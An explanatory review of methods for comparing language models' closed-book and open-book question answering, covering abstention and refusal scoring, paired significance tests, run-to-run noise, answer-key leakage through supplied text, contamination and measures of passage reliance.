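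Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages automatically. Its labels were right for 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had also labelled. They then examined how models of the time responded to three sets of questions, with these main results:

- **Supplied text made models less willing to decline.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 100% and 18.6%. Gemini surely knew some of the answers, so a closed-book refusal rate of 100% probably reflects the prompt more than the model's knowledge.
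- **Models often answered correctly from insufficient text.** They did so 35% to 62% of the time, mostly because they already knew the answer. In other cases, they guessed between two options or combined a fragment in the text with something they knew.

A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. For some models and datasets, this raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by 2% to 10%.

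A clear instruction to decline works much better when evidence is missing than when it is false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different passages. The prompt told them to decline if the text lacked enough information. When no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When one of the five passages supported a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. This fell only to 37.8% when they were told to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient.

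Setiawan also tried comparing each open-book answer with the model's closed-book answer and declining if the two conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%. But the models also answered only 33.4% of the questions when every passage was a gold passage, compared with 79.3% under the simple instruction.

### Passages that name only a category

A passage that narrows the answer down can lead to more wrong answers than one that gives no clue. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) uses 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, or which disease makes it unsafe to use. The options for each question are five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". There are three kinds of reference page, all built from Wikipedia articles and research abstracts. A named page gives the disease, a category page gives only the broader group it belongs to, and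 a silent page discusses the drug but mentions neither. For example, the listed answer for lovastatin is a specific inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), and its category page mentions only hyperlipidemia.

The main analysis kept 481 questions in which all four wrong options were closely related to the correct disease, so the category alone could not rule them out.

| Model | Category page: correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Silent page: correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
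|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5 | 18.1 | 55.3 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 83.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 37.2 | 44.7 | 18.1 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 75.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of the category because the two kinds of page came with different questions, and the models made more errors on the category questions even closed-book. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared the result for each question with the closed-book result for the same question. Both kinds of page reduced wrong answers on average across the three models, silent pages by 18.8 points and category pages by 11.0.

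They also edited 130 named pages to test the same facts in both conditions. They replaced the disease with its category in one version and deleted every sentence that mentioned it in the other. Compared with deletion, keeping the category lowered refusals by 17.4 points and raised correct answers by 12.3 points and wrong ones by 5.1. Correct answers probably rose more because the category ruled out unrelated diseases, which were among the options in many of these questions.

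Telling a model to decline if the page names only a broad category can make one model far more cautious and have almost no effect on another. With this instruction, OLMo 2's refusal rate on category pages rose from 18.1% to 56.3%, but its refusal rate on pages that named the disease also rose, from 7.5% to 27.4%. Granite's refusal rate on category pages went from 43.3% to 41.9%.

### How scoring refusals changes the verdict

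Fasolino's model scored 0% on ordinary accuracy when given irrelevant passages. *RefusalBench* (2025) and *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) count a refusal as correct when the passages lack the answer. By that rule, the same 147 responses would score 100%.

Most well-known benchmarks give no credit for declining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among them. On such a test, a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has probability p of being right should answer only if

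p − (1 − p)·c > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, as in Pham and Tran's system. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the required confidence in the prompt, so that a model has a threshold for deciding when to decline.

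The penalty can reverse a finding about whether supplied text helps. The table applies the penalty to the average changes from closed-book evaluation in the study by Rayeed and colleagues.

| Page | Change in correct answers | Change in wrong answers | Change in refusals | Change in score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −9.8 | −18.8 | +28.5 | +9.0 |
| Category only | −3.7 | −11.0 | +14.7 | +7.3 |

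Silent pages and category pages both lowered ordinary accuracy, and silent pages lowered it more. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, both raised the score, and silent pages raised it slightly more. The break-even penalty is about half a point for silent pages and a third of a point for category pages.

The scoring rule can also reverse a comparison of prompts. Kim and colleagues report a reliability score alongside accuracy:

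reliability = (share answered × share not wrong) + (share declined × accuracy)

On Natural Questions, with a mix of informative and uninformative passages, allowing Qwen2.5 7B to decline lowered its accuracy from 45.2% to 37.9%. It also cut wrong answers, which don't include refusals, from 54.7% to 19.8%, so reliability rose from 45.3% to 62.3%.

When Fasolino altered the retrieved passages, 57.6% of the responses that repeated a planted falsehood also said that the information was insufficient. A scorer that searches only for refusal phrases would count these responses as safe, even though the user would still read the false claim.

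Counting refusals separately shows how many correct answers are lost when a model is allowed to decline. When every passage was a gold passage, Setiawan's instruction turned 378 answers into refusals. About 205 of those answers had been wrong and 173 had been right. Ordinary accuracy registers only the loss of the 173 correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and wrong answers are penalized, the instruction raises the total score once the penalty exceeds about 0.84 points.

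## How should a comparison of the two modes be designed?

In a sound comparison, the evaluator asks the same model the same questions under several conditions that differ only in the supplied text, and repeats each condition often enough to separate the effect of the text from chance. Running each question once without text and once with it measures the net change in accuracy, but doesn't show why answers changed or how many would have changed anyway.

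### Which conditions to run

| Condition | Text supplied | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | What the model can answer from memory |
| Gold passage | Only the passage that contains the answer | How well the model uses the right text when it has nothing to search through |
| Retrieved passages | Whatever the search system returns | How much of that benefit survives the search |
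| Full source | The whole document that contains the gold passage | How much survives when the model has to find the passage itself |
| Irrelevant text | Text from another question, equal in length to the text it replaces | How much of the change comes from adding any text at all |

Evaluators often leave out the condition in which the model gets a passage from a different question, although it can change the conclusion. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG, a system that compresses a passage into a single vector and gives the model that vector instead of the text. On TriviaQA, its F1 score was 19.4 with no passage, 24.8 with a passage from a different question, and 29.9 with the passage retrieved for the question. About half of the gain therefore did not depend on having the right passage.

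F1 falls when an answer contains extra words, so the wrong passage may have changed the form of the answers more than their content. When Oh and colleagues checked only whether the output contained an accepted answer, the effect of the wrong passage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A compressed passage is an unusual input, so the proportion could be quite different with ordinary text.

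The control text needs to be as long as the text it replaces, because Du and colleagues found that length alone can lower accuracy. A 100-word gold passage and a 10,000-word full source therefore need separate controls.

### The four-condition protocol

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combined the first four conditions into a protocol. The questions, instructions, model settings and scoring stay the same throughout. A ratio then expresses how much of the gold passage's benefit the model still gets from a longer or less reliable text:

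recovered share = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Here S_no is the closed-book score, S_oracle is the score with the gold passage, and S_c is the score with either the full source or the retrieved passages. If a model scores 24 closed-book, 77 with gold passages and 59 with retrieved ones, the retrieved passages raise the score by 35 points, which is 66% of the 53-point gain from gold passages.

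No single score can replace the full set of scores, as Xia shows with counterexamples. Two systems may both score 60% with retrieved passages, but if one scored 10% closed-book and the other 50%, the passages helped the first far more. Two systems may both gain 30 points from retrieval, but if gold passages would have added 40 points for one and 80 for the other, they achieved 75% and 38% of the possible gain. A search system may also return the right passage every time while the model still fails to answer correctly.

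The ratio is invalid if the gold passage does not raise the score, because there is no benefit to recover, and it is unstable if the benefit is tiny. For example, a model that scores 70% closed-book, 71% with gold passages and 74% with retrieved ones has a recovered share of 400%.

Xia calculates the ratio within groups of similar questions and averages only the valid groups. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this excluded 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each of the three main models. All the excluded groups contained questions that compare two things, and the models had scored 70% to 78% on them closed-book. The filter therefore removes many of the questions on which supplied text could lower scores the most. In the excluded groups, Gemma 3 12B scored 77.5 closed-book and 65.1 with the full source, and the average ratio omits this loss. The averages also count any negative ratio as zero. Xia reports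 the plain scores alongside the ratios for such reasons, but those scores show only the net change, so a full report should also list gained and lost answers separately.

The study tested five models on HotpotQA and on synthetic questions with known evidence. The table gives F1 scores over all 200 questions in each set.

| Model | HotpotQA, closed-book | Full source | Retrieved | Gold | Synthetic, closed-book | Full source | Retrieved | Gold |
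|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.1 | 73.3 | 59.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 53.8 | 97.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.1 | 68.9 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 0.8 | 52.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.1 | 66.8 | 56.1 | 79.1 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 84.5 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 64.9 | 55.2 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 72.9 | 93.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.2 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 83.0 | 2.2 | 62.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

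On HotpotQA, models scored 10 to 15 points higher with the full source than with retrieved passages. The search returned only three short passages, which often omitted one of the facts a question required. Returning 16 passages raised the scores of the three main models by about 4 to 7 points, but they still scored lower than with the full source.

On the synthetic questions, the retrieved extracts did far better than the full source. Xia attributes this to difficulty in using long text, but the software may instead have passed on only about the last 5,000 tokens, which would be a simpler explanation. Such a cut would produce the pattern seen in a larger test. Qwen2.5 14B recovered all the benefit from sources of 4,000 tokens, 60% from 8,000, 30% from 16,000 and 16% from 32,000, and the other two models tested fell to nearly the same values. With the longest sources, the Qwen models recovered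 everything when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text and almost nothing when it was in the first eight tenths. Xia set the limit at 32,768 tokens, so such a cut would have been a fault, and the published scores can't rule it out. A log of how many tokens the model received would show whether this happened.

### Separating reading from reasoning

Hard reasoning questions need another condition, because a model may have the right document but overlook the idea it needs, or have the idea but fail to apply it. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. Doctoral students wrote questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each question, they listed the required concepts, such as theorems and formulas, and assembled a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average. They checked that the relevant documents contained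 the concepts, that the distractors did not, and that no document stated the answer.

| Text supplied | Average accuracy of 14 models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.9 |
| List of concepts | 75.4 |
| Relevant documents | 62.9 |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 |

Giving the models the list of concepts raised their score by 19.5 points, which measures what they lacked or failed to recall. Replacing the list with documents lowered the score by 12.5 points, because the models then had to extract the concepts themselves. Adding distractors lowered it by another 11.7 points. Even with the list, the models failed on a quarter of the questions, so much of the remaining difficulty lay in the reasoning.

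Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with the full document set than with no text. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each gained a little over five points. Distractors may not be the only cause of the drop. For models that could not reliably process the whole set, Ying and colleagues used a program that by default shortens any text over 30,000 characters to its first and last 15,000. A single theoretical paper can exceed that limit. If the program cut the combined set, adding distractors would also have pushed relevant text out of the prompt.

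The closed-book scores are surprisingly high, since a question was included only if a screening model failed it three times in a row without the concepts. But a model that answers a question correctly half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing it all three times, and the tested models may also have been able to answer questions that the screening model couldn't. Because one model's failure on a question doesn't show that another would fail, every tested model needs its own closed-book run.

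### Testing the net gain

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book and 640 open-book. Two supplied texts could produce this result in very different ways.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 540 | 599 |
| Gained | 100 | 41 |
| Lost | 60 | 1 |
| Wrong in both modes | 300 | 359 |
| Share of known questions lost | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of unknown questions gained | 25.0% | 10.3% |

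McNemar's test asks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. If the text had no net effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the common version, with a small correction for treating whole numbers as continuous:

χ² = (|gained − lost| − 1)² / (gained + lost)

The formula excludes questions that the model gets right in both modes or wrong in both, because they carry no information about the difference. χ² is 39²/160 = 9.5 for Text A and 39²/42 = 36.2 for Text B. Chance alone would produce a value at least as large about twice in a thousand tests for Text A, and about twice in a billion for Text B.

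*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 answers change, treating each change as a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight gains and one loss among 20 cases. The probability of a split at least that uneven in nine tosses is 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or 3.9%.

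Both net gains are significant at the usual 5% level, but Text B's is more certain. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points for Text A and from 2.8 to 5.2 for Text B. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 60% with 64% as if they came from different questions would get a p-value of about 6.5% for both texts and might conclude that neither helped.

The number of changed answers also determines how many questions a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for gained and lost answers, becomes

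N = 7.85 × (share gained + share lost − change²) / change²

For an 80% chance of detecting a four-point change at the 5% significance threshold, a comparison needs about 780 questions with Text A's pattern and 200 with Text B's. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

Text A and Text B produce the same net gain but suit different uses. Text B is better for a user whose priority is to keep answers that were already right. Text A can help more if a system uses it selectively. A system that always picked the right mode for each question would score 70.0% with Text A and 64.1% with Text B.

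McNemar's test can't show that a text is harmless. A text that corrected 80 answers and made 80 others wrong would show no net effect. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when ten of them concern the same document. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. When questions in the same subject were treated as related, the number rose to six.

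Lopsided counts can also expose a mistake in the design. In an earlier version of his study, Fasolino compared answers given with the original passages to answers from a baseline that was supposed to contain no altered passages. Fourteen answers were right with the original passages and wrong in the baseline, and only one was the reverse. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. A rounding rule had altered one passage in the baseline every time. After he corrected it, the counts were one and zero.

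### Answers that change by chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it will get about 70 right in one closed-book run, and an evaluator might label those 70 as known. In a second closed-book run, the model will miss about 21 of those 70 and correctly answer about 21 of the other 30. An evaluator who tested only the known questions, and supplied a text that had no effect, would therefore see accuracy fall from 100% to about 70%.

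This is regression to the mean. Any group chosen for its high scores owes some of them to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the text has no effect, then

expected gains = expected losses = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Questions that the model always or never answers correctly add nothing to the sum, and a question at 50% adds the most.

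The formula shows that Text A's apparent harm could be due to chance. If the model had a 70% probability of answering each of 286 of the 1,000 questions correctly, with or without the text, chance alone would produce about 60 gains and 60 losses. Another 40 gains caused by the text would bring the totals to Text A's 100 gained and 60 lost. The text would then have produced the net gain of four points without causing any of the losses.

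Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured this illusion in SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents on each task with and without a "skill", a folder of instructions, reference documents and scripts. Each combination of agent and task had at most three runs per condition. Zhang and Long set aside one run per condition and used the others to pick combinations in which the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time without the skill. The skill appeared to lower success by 16.1 points in the runs used for picking, but by only 0.5 points in the runs set aside, which is indistinguishable from zero.

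They also picked the combinations in which the skill appeared to do harm. The average drop shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8), so some of the harm may be real, although a server failure affecting several runs of one condition could have caused the same effect. The tasks involve writing and running code, but the same arithmetic applies to answering questions.

Averaging over repeated runs makes the comparison less noisy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the noise from varying answers, but this was the larger of the two in most of the benchmarks he examined when he used paired comparisons, which compare models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points to pass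 the 5% significance threshold in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaging. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero is a poor substitute for averaging. The model then gives the same answer to the same prompt, but if two answers were nearly tied, any change to the prompt can still flip the result.

Researchers can use closed-book runs alone to estimate how much change to expect by chance. In their test with random letters, Zhang and colleagues sampled from each question's 20 closed-book runs, labelled some samples as if the model had been given text, and calculated the same measures. Any effect in this mock comparison is noise. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the average decline among the worst-affected tenth of questions was 20.6 points in the real comparison and 10.6 in the mock one, so about half of the apparent harm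 was noise. They subtracted this noise from their main results.

Another remedy is to use separate runs for selecting questions and for measuring the effect. Zhang and colleagues also picked the worst-affected tenth from half of the runs and measured the decline in the other half, which gave 12.0 points for GPT-5.5, close to the 10.0 left after the subtraction. An evaluator with a small budget can apply the same principle with two closed-book runs and one open-book run. The first closed-book run selects the known questions, and the second shows how many of them the model misses anyway:

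net loss on known questions = share missed open-book − share missed in the second closed-book run

For the questions with a 70% success rate, both shares would be 30%, so the loss would correctly be zero. The result is still a net figure, because the text may help on some of the selected questions and hurt on others. Counting the helped and hurt questions separately requires many runs per question.

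The illusion also affects systems that decide when to supply text. Zhang and Long tested a rule that withholds a skill if the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time without it. On the runs used to make that decision, the rule beat always supplying the skill by 2.9 points. When they shuffled the labels so that the skill could have no effect, the rule appeared to gain even more, 4.5 points. On runs they had set aside, it gained only 0.1 points. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each run passes three in a row 34% of the time. When that happens, the rule withholds the skill and is credited with a 100% success rate, so luck alone adds about ten points on average.

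### Checking what the model received

An evaluator needs to check the text in the final prompt, not just the search results. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a system with a limit on the length of the supplied text. On HotpotQA, the average F1 was 0.60 when the prompt contained a listed answer and 0.12 when it did not. Among questions for which the search had found every gold document, 27% lost the answer when the system fitted the passages into the prompt. (In a minority of those, the answer was still there in other words.)

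Checking that a passage contains the listed answer is only a first check, because many of Pandey's gold passages probably mentioned the answer without supporting it. A person or a second model should also read at least a sample of the passages and judge whether each one answers the question. That judge should not see the tested model's answers, which the agents in the MexRegQA audit did see.

The supplied text may also reveal how the marking works. In one SkillsBench task, the agent had to calculate a distance from earthquake data, and the marking program accepted only answers within 0.01 km of 3,878.27 km. The map projection needed to get that answer was given in the skill but not in the task. The ordinary great-circle method gives 3,552.98 km, which the program marks wrong. Success on this task rose from 4.9% to 77.1% with the skill. Zhang and Long found three such tasks, with an average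 gain of 74.6 points compared with 18.7 across the benchmark. Some of that gain came from real guidance, but they did not measure how much by rerunning the agents with complete instructions. In a question-answering test, a passage can have the same effect by showing that the answer key gives a figure in thousands or a name in a particular form. Stating the required form in every prompt, including the closed-book one, removes the advantage.

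The closed-book prompt needs checking too. One of the programs that ran SkillsBench agents had 48 skills of its own, and their descriptions appeared in four of six prompts that were supposed to contain no skills. Saving the complete prompt for every run makes such errors easy to find.

### Matching the prompts and the marking

The instructions in the two modes should differ only where the supplied text requires it. Lai and Huang found that wording alone can reverse the apparent effect of a passage. If the closed-book prompt says "answer from your own knowledge" and the open-book prompt says "answer only from the context", the comparison therefore measures the effect of the instructions as well as the mode. It is better to use one prompt that allows the model to use its own knowledge and any text provided, and to leave the space for text empty in the closed-book run. Both modes should also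 give the same permission to decline and ask for the same answer format.

A test of whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the text needs a separate report.

Because exact match tends to favour open-book answers, an evaluator should also mark the answers with an LLM judge and check whether the conclusion changes. The judge should see the question, the answer key and the model's answer, but not the passage or the mode. A judge from a different family than the tested models is also safer. In the reasoning sandbox, a version of Doubao 1.6 marked the answers of all 14 models, including Doubao 1.6.

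A person can correct most of the remaining grading errors with little effort by reading the changed answers first. In the example with Text A, that means reading 160 pairs of answers instead of 2,000 separate ones. If a judge had marked "Dec. 1972" wrong and "December 1972" right, the pair would appear as a gain, and the person checking would remove it. Errors that affect both modes equally change both scores but not the difference between them. Malformed answers need a rule fixed in advance. Xia counted them as wrong in every condition, so that no condition benefited from discarding its failures.

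### Guessing and ceilings

On a multiple-choice test, guessing raises the lower score more than the higher one and so makes the gain look smaller. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses at random among m options on the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s)/m, so s = (m × score − 1)/(m − 1)

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a closed-book score of 40% means it knows 20% of the answers, and an open-book score of 85% means it knows 80%. The score rises by 45 points, but the share of answers the model knows rises by 60. Half of the questions counted as known in the closed-book run are lucky guesses, and the model would miss three quarters of those, on average, in a second closed-book run.

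Models seldom guess at random, because they can often rule out some options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much this helps. They pooled the four options from each of five questions about the same passage into one list of 20, and had the model assign an answer to each question. A model that recognises the right answers should score the same, while one that chose by elimination should do worse. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 3 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by 24. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate the ability of weak models more than that of strong ones.

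Pooling does not remove every clue. When Eltahir and colleagues took away the passages, models kept 44% of their accuracy on QuALITY in the ordinary format and 51% in the pooled one. Guessing would give only about 5% in the pooled format, so the models must have matched many questions to options by their wording or from memory. A simpler check is to ask the same questions without options, as Li and colleagues did with their news questions.

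A low count of losses over a whole benchmark may only mean that the model had few correct answers to lose. In 58% of the combinations that Zhang and Long examined, the agent failed every run without the skill, so the skill could not make it do worse. In another 18%, it passed every run, so the skill could not help. Dividing losses by the number of questions the model gets right without the supplied text, and gains by the number it gets wrong, corrects for this.

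### Points, ratios and odds

The way a gain is measured can determine which model appears to benefit more from supplied text. Suppose the text raises one model's score from 20% to 40% and another's from 60% to 80%. Both gain 20 percentage points. The first model improves more relative to its starting score, which doubles, while the second's rises by a third. But the second model closes half of its gap to 100%, compared with a quarter for the first.

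Percentage points remain the best main unit for most purposes. Relative measures answer narrower questions and can behave strangely near zero. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) defines the gain on a single question as

gain = log[(quality with text + ε) / (quality without text + ε)]

where ε is 10⁻¹², a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer that improves from 0.5 to a perfect 1 has a gain of 0.7, while one that improves from 0 to a nearly worthless 0.01 has a gain of 23. An average over many questions would mostly reflect how many answers had scored exactly zero.

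Log-odds are more useful for comparing questions or models that start from different levels. For k right answers in n runs, Zhang and colleagues use

log-odds = log[(k + ½) / (n − k + ½)]

The added halves keep the log-odds finite when k is 0 or n. A one-unit increase in log-odds raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but only from 90% to 96%, so the same shift produces a smaller gain in percentage points near the ceiling. An evaluator can report both units to check whether a strong model's smaller gain is due only to the scale.

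### What to report

- The full prompt for each condition, the model version, its settings, and the length of the text it received.
- The number of answers gained, lost, right in both modes and wrong in both, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
- The change in percentage points, losses as a share of known questions, and gains as a share of unknown ones.
- The result of McNemar's test and an interval for the net change, allowing for questions that share a document.
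- The number of runs per condition, the noise floor from closed-book runs, and which runs selected the known questions.
- The scores with gold passages and with irrelevant text of equal length.
- The share of passages that settle the question, judged from the final prompt.
- The marking rule, the judge model if there is one, and how many of the changed answers a person read.
- For multiple-choice tests, the score expected from guessing and, if possible, the result without options.

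## What do the two scores each say about a model?

A closed-book score mainly shows what a model can recall, although it also reflects reasoning on questions that need it. An open-book score reflects both reading and recall, because a model that already knows the answer can give it without using the passage.

Suppose two models both score 80% open-book. The first knows the answers to 60% of the questions and finds the answer in the passage for half of the rest. The second knows only 20% but finds the answer for three quarters of the rest. If both had to answer from documents they knew nothing about, such as a company's internal records, the first would score about 50% and the second about 75%. The gain from the passages doesn't directly measure reading either. It is 20 points for the first model and 60 for the second, which greatly exaggerates the difference in how well they read.

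### What inflates a closed-book score

As the nanochat results showed, a closed-book score depends on how well the questions match the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the study of models trained on anonymised text, also trained ordinary models for comparison. One with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.4% closed-book on SQuAD when trained on 2.5 billion tokens, but 24.7% when trained on 10 billion. The score probably dropped because Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs, made up nearly nine tenths of the smaller training set, while the larger one was a broader mix.

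Training text matches a test most closely when it contains the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. The score then counts memorised answers, which may not help the model with other questions on the same subject. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search and 24.0% with neither tools nor reasoning, according to Section 6 of an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. The summary treats the 24.0% score as a sign of limited contamination, though the model may have learned some of the facts from ordinary web pages.

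Contamination also makes supplied text look less useful. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly without a passage. With passages, it still gets those right and also answers 90% of the others correctly, so it scores 94% open-book. If it had also memorised the answers to another 15% of the questions, its closed-book score would rise to 55%, but its open-book score only to 95.5%. The apparent benefit of the passages would fall from 54 points to 40.5, even though the model's ability to use them had not changed.

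Scores can also depend on who wrote the questions. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, most of them written by language models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.6% on questions written by a Claude model and 77.5% on those by other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0% on questions from its own family and 81.1% on those by other models. Khudov suggests that Claude's questions kept some trace of its style, while Gemini's were harder, since they were difficult for every model.

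### Taking recall out of the test

When a model answers "December 1972" after reading a gold passage about the last Moon walk, the answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage or already had the date in memory. Changing the date in the passage would show this, but the result would also depend on whether the model followed the passage rather than its memory when the two disagreed. Questions about invented subjects avoid this conflict because the model has no memorized answer to them.

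For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired people through a contractor to write 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each about imaginary people, places and events. One describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions about each document after seeing only a summary of it, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the full text.

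The answerable questions worked as intended, since several models did poorly on them without the documents and much better with them. On TriviaQA, the same models scored about as well without the documents as with them, and the GPT models did slightly better without them. A high open-book score on TriviaQA is therefore almost no evidence that those models could read the documents.

All 16 models with results on both datasets scored higher on TriviaQA than on RepLiQA, whose documents are invented. Command R+ scored half as high on RepLiQA. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory than on the supplied text. The gap alone can't establish this, because the questions and answers also differ. The score was the share of the listed answer's words that appeared in the response, and a high score is harder to reach on RepLiQA because its answers are often longer.

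The rankings are more informative. On TriviaQA without documents, the larger model in each family did better. With RepLiQA's documents, however, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the result shows that the model that recalls more facts without documents may not be the better choice for answering questions about private documents.

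An invented document is no longer unfamiliar once a model has trained on it. Monteiro and colleagues released RepLiQA in five parts to delay this, but they published the last part in June 2025, so newer models may have seen all of it. Evaluators can check for this by asking the questions closed-book, and they can do the same with questions written from fresh news. If a model can answer questions about Greenfield University without the document, the test no longer measures only how well it reads.

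The alternative is to change the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". It did the same to the questions and passages at test time, then put the names back into the answers. The table compares the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model with the one trained on labels, using SQuAD. Both models also trained on SQuAD's practice questions.

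| Training text | Closed-book (%) | With passage (%) | Gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.4 | 55.9 | +22.5 | 34% |
| Names replaced | 1.8 | 59.8 | +58.0 | 59% |

The second model gained more than twice as much from the passages, but it ended up only 3.9 points ahead. It evidently didn't need stored facts to read them. The ordinary model may have read the passages less well, or it may have lost some of the answers it knew, and we can't tell which from the net scores.

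The labels could account for part of the result. A model asked closed-book about "PERSON184" can't tell who the question is about, so it would fail even if it had stored the fact. With a passage, the labels may also make the possible answers easier to spot. The closed-book score of 1.8% therefore doesn't measure how much the model has stored.

Replacing names also made the model search more often. When models could choose whether to search Wikipedia, the version trained on 10 billion tokens without names searched for 56% of Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the ordinary version. The version trained without names gave unsupported answers to 13.2% of items, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary version.

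### Which questions and answers depend on the passage?

Most evaluators can't write thousands of documents or train their own models. They can instead flag the questions that don't need the source. Khudov built the wine questions from facts in official registers, journals and Wikipedia, then had a panel of three language models judge whether each question could be answered without its source fact. The panel flagged 1,601 questions as answerable and left 1,665 unflagged.

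On average, the 16 configurations scored 32.6 points higher on the flagged questions. This gap compares two groups of questions, although Khudov calls it a contrast between closed-book and source-grounded performance. The paper doesn't say that the models received the source facts for either group, so the gap doesn't measure how much a supplied passage raises scores.

Questions that one set of models can answer from memory tend to be easier for other models too. This is partly because the panel consisted of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the tested models included all three families. Easy questions don't fully explain the gap, which was still 26.4 points among the questions rated hardest, though a Gemini model assigned those ratings.

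The unflagged questions don't isolate reading either. Claude Opus 4.7 and o3 scored about 70% on them, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Another reason to run every model closed-book is that the questions a person can answer are a poor guide to what a model knows. On a sample of questions, the panel judged about 83% answerable without the source, while a human reviewer could answer only about 12%. Khudov attributes the difference to the wine knowledge that models learn in training.

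A flag on the question also can't show whether a particular answer came from the passage. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, estimate this by comparing how surprising the response is to a language model with and without the passage. Their measure of surprise is a form of perplexity:

P = (1/N) · Σ 1/pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th word or word fragment of the response, given everything before it. The calculation leaves out function words such as "and", and words that already appear in the question, because the passage would hardly affect them. If P_E is the perplexity with an empty space where the passage would go, and P_C is the perplexity with the passage, then

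ConSens = 2/(1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = log(P_E/P_C)

Substituting for r gives a simpler form:

ConSens = (P_E − P_C)/(P_E + P_C)

The score approaches 1 if the passage makes the response much more likely, is 0 if the passage makes no difference, and approaches −1 if it makes the response much less likely.

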